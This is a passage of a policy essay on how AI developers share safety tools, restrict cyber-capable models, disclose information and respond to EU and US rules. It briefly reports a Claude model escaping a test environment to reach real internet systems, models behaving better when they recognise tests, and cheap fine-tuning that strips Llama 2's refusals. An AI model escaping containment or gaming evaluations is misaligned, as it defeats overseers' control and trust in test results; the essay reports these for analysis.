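Developers lose the least money by giving away evaluation software, filters and watermarks, because they build these for their own use anyway. An incident report is also cheap to write, but publishing it can cost the developer a lot. The commercial cost of sharing varies most for papers. A paper on measuring flattery gives a rival nothing to sell, while one on training a model to reason could give away months of the developer's lead.

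### Tools anyone can use

Anthropic released Petri, a program for testing how models behave, in October 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. A researcher describes a situation, such as an office assistant finding evidence of fraud. One model, the auditor, plays the user and simulates the tools and documents. A second model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores the tested model for deception, flattery or help with harmful requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports deception, among other problems, in first trials on 14 leading models.

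Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests more realistic, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Version 3.0 can test a model with the same software and instructions it would have in real use. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

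With version 3.0, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools. This went further than its transfer of MCP, which Anthropic employees continued to lead. Anthropic said it wanted outsiders to see Petri's results as neutral. It also has a commercial reason to want this, because customers have more reason to trust a good score when the model's developer doesn't control the test.

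OpenAI's main contribution is a filter that doesn't need retraining when its rules change. Most filters do, because they learn one set of rules in training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes two open-weight models, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that read the deployer's own written rules each time they check a message. The contract company could write a rule against helping users hide assets and amend it the same afternoon. OpenAI released the models in October 2025 under the Apache licence. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* notes OpenAI's caveat that ordinary filters trained on large sets of examples still do better on complex cases.

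OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit with $27 million in funding that supplies moderation software to platforms too small to develop their own. ROOST called the filter a shared resource that "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". OpenAI cannot take back the released weights, but it could stop improving them at any time. It was still supporting the filter in March 2026, when its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-made rules for protecting teenagers. The filter also complements OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models by making them easier for cautious businesses to adopt.

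Meta also published a series of filters for Llama, called Llama Guard, and released the fourth in April 2025. The filters came under Llama's own licence, so the largest rivals needed permission to use them. Meta presents extra training as the safeguard in Muse Spark Open, and its announcement of that model does not mention Llama Guard.

Google has shared only part of SynthID, its system for marking what its models produce. In the version for text, a secret key and the preceding words determine a random-looking score for each possible next word. The system makes the model more likely to choose words with high scores. In a simplified version, each word scores 0 or 1, so the average score of unmarked text is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n for a text of n words. If the mark raises the average to 0.55, a text of 25 words is only half a standard deviation above normal, too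 little to show that it is marked. At 400 words, the difference is two standard deviations.

Google published this text watermarking method and its code in October 2024, but kept its systems for images, sound and video private. In May 2025 it opened a detector to selected testers, and that November it let users of its Gemini app check whether Google's tools had made an image. Google has good reason to be cautious, because a forger with unlimited private use of the detector could alter a picture little by little until the detector no longer found the watermark. Publishing the text method has a different weakness, since anyone running an open-weight model can leave the watermark out.

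### Tests and warnings between rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Each firm relaxed some of its safeguards for the other. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to cooperate with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini answered far more of the questions and got more wrong.

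OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted some embarrassment, which was easier because each could embarrass the other. The risk was also limited because all the models were already on sale, so neither firm saw anything it could not have bought. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, WIRED reported, but said it would keep access open for safety tests. Both companies have since replaced the models they compared, so the results are now mostly useful as proof that competitors can test each other's models.

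Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. For example, if Google finds a prompt that gets past Gemini's safeguards, it can warn OpenAI before the technique spreads.

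These warnings are a club good, available only to members. Secrecy makes members more willing to admit a weakness and keeps the details from attackers, but it also excludes the Chinese developers, small firms and everyone who runs an open-weight model. It also prevents outsiders from knowing how often members warn each other or whether they hold back the worst cases.

Public incident reports are rarer and riskier for the firm that publishes them. Anthropic's *Security* page lists one from 30 July 2026 that disclosed three cases in which a Claude model got out of a test environment and reached real systems on the internet. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face the same month. A firm may find it easier to disclose an incident while a competitor is in the news, and some laws now require certain reports. Anthropic's September report on misuse is less risky for the company because its case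 studies are about criminals the company caught.

### Two clubs for finding software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company did not put the model on general sale. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that received access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and says over 40 other organisations also received it. After their free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, about six times what Claude Opus 5.5 cost in October.

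Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to the project in June. Each had to meet security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that a successful attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. In August it began offering others the model's results without access to the model itself. *Claude Security*, a scanner for business customers, would run Mythos 5 on a customer's code and return a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer because the customer cannot ask the model for an attack. Anthropic bills the scans like any other use of Claude, so it now sells a service based on the restricted model.

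OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, began from a different principle. CyberScoop quotes the company as saying that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that anyone who passes its checks should get access. In practice, the two programmes have become similar. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a Blue tier for ordinary defence and a more tightly supervised Red tier for simulated attacks. Security and consulting firms such as CrowdStrike and Accenture can use the models on a client's behalf without giving the client direct access. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for local governments, hospitals' suppliers and other essential services, and in November it again limited a new security model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops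 AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

OpenAI's *Daybreak* limits registration for the subsidy to state and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers, so a hospital supplier would have to qualify as one of these. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counts training and technical support towards the $1 billion as well as model access, and most of this costs OpenAI less than its list price.

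### What the clubs fixed

Companies that scanned their own code did well. The first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. These firms employ engineers to fix the flaws the model finds.

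Open-source projects often have no such engineers. By the same date, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Anthropic pointed out that many of the reports were only weeks old and that maintainers release some fixes without public notice.

The later counts differ wildly because they divide by different things.

| Programme and date | Flaws counted | Fixed | Share |
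|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, May 2026 | 530 serious flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 75 | 14% |
| Glasswing's public ledger, 2 November | 37,966 possible flaws, most of them unpublished | 217 | 0.6% |
| Anthropic's disclosure programme, late November | 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects | 629 | 12% |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet, late 2026 | 1,885 issues in 65 open-source projects | 458 patches accepted | 24% |

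The lowest figure comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. The figure is a poor measure of failure because people can't fix flaws they haven't heard about, and Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public. VulnCheck itself traced 442 officially numbered flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger marked as fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives the higher count of 629.

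The records are still inconsistent. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 202 fixes in Anthropic's ledger and 421 on its dashboard. Garrity also found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

In October, Anthropic started sending unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, because checking every finding by hand had become the bottleneck (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). By early November, maintainers of the download tool curl had rejected 19 of the project's 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to judge nine. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, has a human engineer review each Patch the Planet finding before a maintainer sees it, and the programme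 also writes and tests patches. This approach probably explains much of the programme's higher share of fixes, though it covers far fewer projects, and counting accepted patches is different from counting fixed flaws.

### For and against keeping the model back

Anthropic's case for restriction depends on timing. In June it expected many other developers to have models as strong as Mythos within six to twelve months, and feared that some would release them without safeguards. If defenders fix flaws before then, attackers with such models cannot use them. Anthropic also said that nobody, itself included, yet had safeguards good enough for a general release.

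The critics object first to which firms were given access. Without it, a bank must use weaker tools against the same attackers that JPMorganChase faces, and a small security company must compete with CrowdStrike. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, says that the two developers' chosen users often included their major business customers. These customers run important systems, so choosing them can be defended on safety grounds, but it also rewards the developers' best buyers.

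Restricting access also makes a developer's claims hard to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic publicity move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The UK's AI Security Institute offers some independent support for Anthropic. It found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks, though these tested attacking rather than finding flaws, which was Schneier's subject.

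The US government blocked Mythos 5 and another Claude model, Fable 5, for several weeks in June on grounds of national security. By July, CNBC's sources were saying that future releases to selected partners would need official approval. A White House official denied this and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

### What developers keep to themselves

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the best general measure of how much firms withhold. A developer gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no questions that it answers adequately in public. Of these questions, 34 cover what went into a model (such as data, labour and computing), 30 cover the model and its tests, and 36 cover its use and effects. The researchers invited companies to submit reports, gathered the information themselves for six that did not,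 and let companies clarify their practices.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave thirteen companies an average of 41 points. IBM got 95, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers made several questions harder and added four companies with low scores. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Better signs of a real decline are that seven of the nine companies that were scored in both years did worse, and that the share of invited companies willing to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent.

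Companies seem to be more transparent when their customers ask for it. The three highest scorers in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which must satisfy lawyers and auditors. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a bad score but gain nothing from an outstanding one.

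Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee openness about anything else. Developers of open-weight models averaged about 50 points and the others about 35, but without IBM the open-weight average falls to 39. The open-weight developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the bottom half.

Research papers show a similar pattern. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its lead. The same year Strauss and colleagues, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six universities. They found that company research was increasingly about testing and training models before release. Problems that appear once people use a model, such as bias, received less attention, and there was little work on medicine,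 finance or addictive design. Companies have the best data on those problems and the most to lose by publishing what they find. A count of published papers cannot show whether companies study these problems privately.

Employees can also become wary of sharing. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates OpenAI's models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said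 they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. To judge, outsiders would need to know what the researchers disclosed and what the rules allowed. Either way, employees may now be less willing to explain how a system works, and evaluators depend on those explanations.

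### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Competitors have a strong reason to help each other with safety because the public often blames a whole industry for one firm's accident. Suppose an accident at any of five AI developers would cost each of them 100 units in lost customers and stricter rules. One developer has a test that would lower the risk of an accident at each of the other four by one percentage point. Sharing it with all four would save that developer 4 units on average, so it should share the test unless the competitive advantage of keeping it private is worth more.

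The same arithmetic gives the developer little reason to take expensive precautions. If lowering its own risk by one point cost 3, the developer would save only 1, although the five firms together would save 5. Shared reputation therefore encourages firms to give others the tools they already have, but gives them much less reason to spend money on safety.

After a leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American chemical industry association made a code of conduct called Responsible Care a condition of membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) tracked the toxic releases of 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. After adjusting for size and line of business, it found that members' plants improved more slowly than other companies' plants. Responsible Care had no outside inspections in those years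 and did not expel anyone for breaking the code, so a company with a poor record could join and benefit from the programme's reputation.

In later work, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that the programme raised members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 per cent but cut their accidents by more than two-thirds. An explosion is sudden and public and hurts the company responsible most, while slow pollution is easier to overlook. AI developers may similarly cooperate against spectacular cyberattacks but neglect harms that build up gradually. That would fit what Strauss and colleagues found.

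Nuclear operators got better results with a much stricter system. Nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how the institute reads out the grades at a private meeting of chief executives to shame the heads of badly run plants in front of their peers. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

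Shaming utilities in private was not always enough, and it worked best when a regulator backed the institute up. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's regulator shut the plant down after finding operators asleep on duty. The institute then wrote a scathing report that helped push out the utility's top executives.

AI developers have copied the nuclear industry's meetings more than its inspections. Nothing the Frontier Model Forum has announced about its agreement lets the Forum inspect members' laboratories, grade them or raise their costs. AI firms would also find such a system harder to accept than nuclear utilities did. The utilities mostly served separate regions, so they could share operating secrets without losing customers. An inspector borrowed from Google would learn a great deal about OpenAI that Google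 could use, so AI inspections would need outsiders, or employees with strict limits on what they could take back to their own firms.

### Are open weights a safety measure?

The July 2026 letter in favour of open weights makes arguments about safety as well as competition. It says outsiders can examine an open-weight model, find its faults and develop protections. It warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders don't see, and that relying on a few of them concentrates the risk. It also says defenders need tools as capable as those of attackers. The trouble Hugging Face had with Claude's safeguards after a break-in at the company supports this last point.

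The letter, which Microsoft hosts, admits that a developer loses control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories want protections aimed at "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is reasonable for harms that people can undo, but a developer cannot recall a published model once harm has been demonstrated.

Safeguards on open weights are also easy to remove. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues retrained Llama 2's largest chat model on one graphics processor for under $200, after which it almost never refused harmful requests. A developer that keeps its weights private can at least watch for misuse and close accounts, as Anthropic did with the operations in its September report, but nobody can do that for a model running on a criminal's own machine.

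Removing dangerous material before training is harder to reverse, because it leaves less dangerous ability for an attacker to uncover. Moonshot took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that leaving cyberattack material out of the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

That is a rare measurement of how much capability a safety measure removes. The filtered model failed twice as many tasks, 19 per cent instead of 9.5. But it kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over its predecessor, so an attacker who downloads it still gets a far better tool than before. General programming skill evidently supplies much of what hacking needs. Defenders are also worse off, because they use the same skills to find flaws in their own systems. The filtering seems to have done Moonshot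 little commercial harm, since Kimi K3.1 Pro still led every other open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index in December. An attacker with suitable data could try to teach the missing material back, and Moonshot's test does not measure how difficult or expensive that would be.

Anthropic worries about missing guardrails and Meta claims that open releases help safety research, but both start from much the same facts. They disagree mainly about how much a downloaded model adds to what an attacker could already do, which depends on the model. Releasing weights that are only as capable as tools already in circulation adds little danger and still helps researchers. The first open model able to do what Mythos Preview did in April would be more dangerous to release.

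Defenders could get some of the benefits of both closed and open release if a developer released a model closed at first, let them use it to repair software, and published the weights once the repairs were in place. In October, open models were about half a year behind on security work, so the head start that Glasswing's members got in April was already running out. By the end of November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic counted. For those projects, paying more people to write and check repairs would probably do more good than withholding the next model for another month.

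## What laws, company charters and public funding change

Governments could pay for those repairs themselves. They can also change firms' incentives to share, for instance by exempting open models from some rules, fining developers that disclose too little, or giving customers a right to leave. Some AI companies have also written a public purpose into their charters, which in principle lets directors share things even when doing so is unprofitable.

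### Europe's discount for open models

The EU's AI Act slightly reduces compliance costs for firms that release their models openly. A firm that offers a general-purpose model in Europe normally has to keep technical documentation for the authorities, provide separate documentation to businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer can skip both kinds of documentation if it publishes the weights and basic information about the model under a free and open-source licence. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a foreign developer that does this also needs no representative in the EU. The exemption does not cover models released for money or models with "systemic risk", meaning those as capable as the most advanced models.

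| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for deployers | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment and incident reports | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

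The Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. By the usual rule of thumb, Moonshot used about 6 × 10²⁴ in total to train Kimi K2 and then K2.5, so K2.5 is below the threshold. Meta's Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters at a time and would exceed the threshold after training on about 40 trillion tokens, which Meta could easily do. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold has the same duties whether or not it publishes the model.

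Many recent licences would fail the test anyway. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a law firm's guide to the Commission's guidelines, explains that a licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies above a certain number of users to obtain another licence. Llama 2's licence and MiniMax M2.7's both fail, and a revenue limit like Kimi K3's presumably fails for the same reason. The guidelines do allow a licence to require credit, as K2.5's does. When Moonshot tightened its terms for K3, it probably gave up any claim to the exemption, so it must have expected more from hosts' payments than from saving on paperwork. (K3 may also have been too large to qualify.)

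### When a penalty opens a model

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, work out when a rule like this would lead a developer to open its model. A regulator sets a threshold of openness, θ (theta), between 0 and 1, and a cost, p, that falls on any model below it. In the AI Act, p is the cost of the duties that open models escape. The developer chooses how open to be, ω (omega), and a deployer then fine-tunes the model, raising its quality from α₀ to α₁. The two firms share an income equal to α₁. The developer's profit is:

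(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − c(1 − ω)α₁ − p (if ω is below θ)

A developer with a fully closed model gets the share δ (delta) of the income. As it opens the model, it loses that share and gains only reputation, worth ε (epsilon) per unit of income. It also pays α₀ω to document the model and release it safely, but saves on hosting, which costs c. The deployer improves the model more when it is more open:

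α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) / 2

For example, when δ = 0.5, ε = 0.15 and c = 0.01, a developer that keeps a good model (α₀ = 1) closed earns 0.49 before any penalty.

| Openness required (θ) | Developer's profit if it complies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | Opens the model if the penalty is above 0.24 |
| 0.5 | −0.12 | Never opens it, and leaves the market if the penalty is above 0.49 |

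A smaller penalty costs the developer money without making it open anything, which Qiu and colleagues call a deadweight loss. At the lower threshold, where the rule works, it mostly moves profit from the developer to the deployer. The deployer's profit rises by 0.12 and the developer's falls by 0.24.

An openness rule backed by a penalty can benefit both firms when the model is weak. With α₀ and ε at 0.1 and no regulation, Qiu and colleagues find that the developer keeps the model closed and the firms earn 0.047 and 0.049. If a rule requires openness of 0.5 and sets a penalty of 0.03, the firms can agree that the developer will take all the income from the part it keeps closed (δ = 1). Their formulas then give a final quality of 0.22 instead of 0.10, and profits of 0.072 for the developer and 0.080 for the deployer. Without the penalty, the deployer could not safely accept those terms, because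 the developer could earn 0.099 by closing the model completely and leaving the deployer with nothing.

These calculations assume a fixed division of income, whereas in the full theory the firms bargain over it each time. The theory also includes only one developer and one deployer, with no rivals, and ignores any danger to the public. Still, it helps explain why the AI Act's exemption gives developers little reason to open their best models. A strong closed model earns a great deal, so its developer would open it only to avoid a large penalty. But the extra cost of staying closed is small for models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ calculations and zero above that threshold. The exemption is more likely to matter to a small firm with a modest model, for which a few months of legal and technical writing is a significant expense.

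### Eighty summaries of training data

Fines have had a clearer effect than the exemption. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with Anthropic's annualized revenue, 3 per cent would be almost $2 billion.

Developers had to publish a summary of their training data a year before they could be fined for not doing so. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026), Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published one. In the week that fines became possible, AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 summaries, including some from all three companies (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By December,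 the running list in AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* had reached 80 summaries, and another 46 models seemed to need one but had none. Some of the increase came from new models, but the timing suggests that the large developers were waiting until they could be fined.

Most of the summaries disclose little. In August AIAL found that no developer had named the websites it collected text from, although the official template asks for them. Many said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which version. AIAL now grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people such as authors who want to know whether a developer used their work. OpenAI's summaries mostly get C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's latest C and D+, and DeepSeek's D+ for both.

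Developers have a financial reason to be vague about their training data. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and a precise list of sources could help others to sue. AIAL noticed that none of the data sources in current lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries. A developer will publish something to avoid a fine for publishing nothing, but it will publish the detail only if it thinks the Commission would also punish a vague answer.

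Developers with no reason to hide their data get much better grades. The few models graded A+ for usefulness come from the Swiss AI Initiative, the French project OpenLLM France and two companies, Pleias and Bria AI. Bria sells image models trained on licensed pictures, so its data is part of what customers pay for. Open weights alone do not lead to better grades. Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer gets the same grades as its closed Muse Spark, and AIAL could not find a summary for OpenAI's gpt-oss or IBM's recent Granite models, even though IBM came first in the 2025 transparency index.

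Smaller developers have barely reacted to the AI Act in public. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched over 4 million description pages, a million discussions and 73 million recorded changes on Hugging Face up to September 2026. They found just over 1,500 mentions of the Act. Most of those on description pages were about who was responsible for complying, often the user, and few explained how to comply. A developer can obey the law without mentioning it, so these counts do not measure compliance. But Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which only 37.8 per cent of models on the site declared a machine-readable licence, and a developer that grants no licence cannot claim the open-source exemption.

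### Washington spares American open models

An executive order of 2 June 2026 allows the US government to examine certain new models in the 30 days before release, if their developers agree. On 4 August the White House showed companies its framework for these reviews. The policy would not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with it who are cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) specifies that the exemption covers models made by US companies. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities need testing, and that officials could still ask to review an open model later if its abilities jumped.

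The exemption saves an open-weight developer some time and uncertainty. If testing delayed a closed model by the full 30 days, it could use up a third of a three-month lead, though a developer can often do other work while officials test. No release so far clearly resulted from the exemption. Six days after the meeting, Meta published Muse Glimmer and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, but that was too soon for the policy to have prompted the work.

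The exemption is odd as a safety measure, because nobody can recall published weights. It makes sense only if American open models stay well behind the closed ones that officials have already tested. Outsiders cannot check how the framework deals with this, because the White House had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* on 10 September, and still had not by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that even the range of models it covers is unclear.

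For Chinese open-weight models, the debate was about whether Americans could use them at all. The White House was still considering a ban in late August, despite protests from Nvidia and other companies, according to Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had declined to impose one. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in October that the government had not added any open-weight developer to its trade blacklist over distillation, and that limits on public purchasing were taking the place of a general ban. (Z.ai was already on the blacklist.)

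In November officials were discussing a milder measure. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a plan to make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The aim would be to discourage use without a new restriction that might anger industry or Beijing. Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, is one company the plan would affect. It said it ran its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. As of 20 November, the government had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over the matter.

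Members of Congress want to go further. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China compares these Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The report argues that Chinese developers are selling at a loss, with state support, to make customers dependent. It quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and cites new licences that require some large users to negotiate as a sign that the developers have begun to charge.

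K3's terms for hosts fit this bargain-then-ripoff pattern. But the comparison with Huawei overstates how locked in a user would be, since a company can keep any model it has downloaded. The committees argue more convincingly that developers adapt and rename these models, so a business may not know it depends on one.

Even an unlikely ban adds to the expected cost of choosing a Chinese model. The contract company would need about $9,000 of engineering time to move off Kimi. If it thinks there is a one in five chance of a ban, the expected cost is $1,800, slightly more than the $1,500 it saves each month by using Kimi instead of Claude Opus 5.5. The company would probably take the risk, but a bank with hundreds of systems to change and a regulator to answer to might not.

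A ban would help American developers of open-weight models, such as Meta, Nvidia and Reflection AI, but it would help closed developers too. Based on the scores of 3 December, the best free model left to Americans would be 177 days behind the leader instead of 93. The government could offset this by supporting domestic open models, as the House report recommends. But *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) found no mention of open weights in the White House's August technology strategy, although the strategy describes its lists as incomplete.

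### The right to leave

The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, also aims directly to make switching cloud providers easier and cheaper. A customer can leave on no more than two months' notice, and the provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days. The provider must hand over the customer's data in a common machine-readable format, and from 12 January 2027 it cannot charge for the switch.

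The Act does not mention AI models, but its broad definition of a cloud service probably covers models that customers rent over the internet. If so, Anthropic would have to let the contract company take its stored documents, its instructions and the model's past answers. The company would probably not get a fine-tuned model, because providers can withhold trade secrets and their own intellectual property. No court has yet decided whether these exceptions cover tuned weights.

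The charges the Act abolishes are small for most users of AI. Amazon's standard price for sending data out of its cloud is about 9 cents a gigabyte, so moving a terabyte of contracts would cost $90, compared with $9,000 for adapting prompts and retesting. The Act has probably already changed cloud prices, though. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all dropped these fees for departing customers in early 2024, and Amazon said its waiver followed the direction of the Data Act. They also had other reasons, including a British investigation of cloud competition.

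The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services, such as Google for search and Android. A gatekeeper must let users move their data continuously to other services and let rivals' products work with its operating system. The Act covers cloud computing and virtual assistants but not AI models as such, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was a gatekeeper at the start of 2026.

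The EU's Digital Markets Act can still reach AI through products that gatekeepers already own. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should be designated as gatekeeper services. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give competing AI services the same access to Android features that Gemini has, and how it must share search data with rivals, possibly including chatbot makers. The Android case would help a rival assistant get onto people's phones. It would not help a business that has built its agents around one model, because the business would still have to rebuild and retest them to switch.

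### A published framework is not a tool

American states have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do if a model reaches a dangerous level. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The Paypers, a trade publication, described New York's terms in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's in July.

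| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Similar duty |
| Notable addition | Protection for whistleblowers | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |

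These laws give developers more reason to disclose safety information. They also reduce a developer's fear that publishing will make it alone look bad, because its main competitors must publish too. The fines are tiny compared with the companies' revenue, so the publicity of a violation would matter more than the penalty. At $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

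There is little evidence that the laws have had an effect, because the leading developers were already publishing frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI released their first ones in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. The laws make it harder for companies to quietly stop publishing them, and they allow a state to act if a company ignores its own published rules.

A framework helps outsiders much less than a shared tool does. A start-up that reads Anthropic's framework can learn that the company tests whether models would sabotage research. To run such tests on its own model, the start-up needs software such as Petri, scenarios and a way to score the answers. None of the three laws requires a developer to give those away. Illinois's audits could create some demand for common tools from 2028, since an auditor who inspects several developers will want to test their models the same way.

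The laws also do little to reward open models. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), only a few closed models are known or expected to exceed that figure, so the law does not cover most open-weight models. Coverage depends on the amount of training computation, and a developer above the threshold would owe the same disclosures even if it published its weights.

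### What the charters permit

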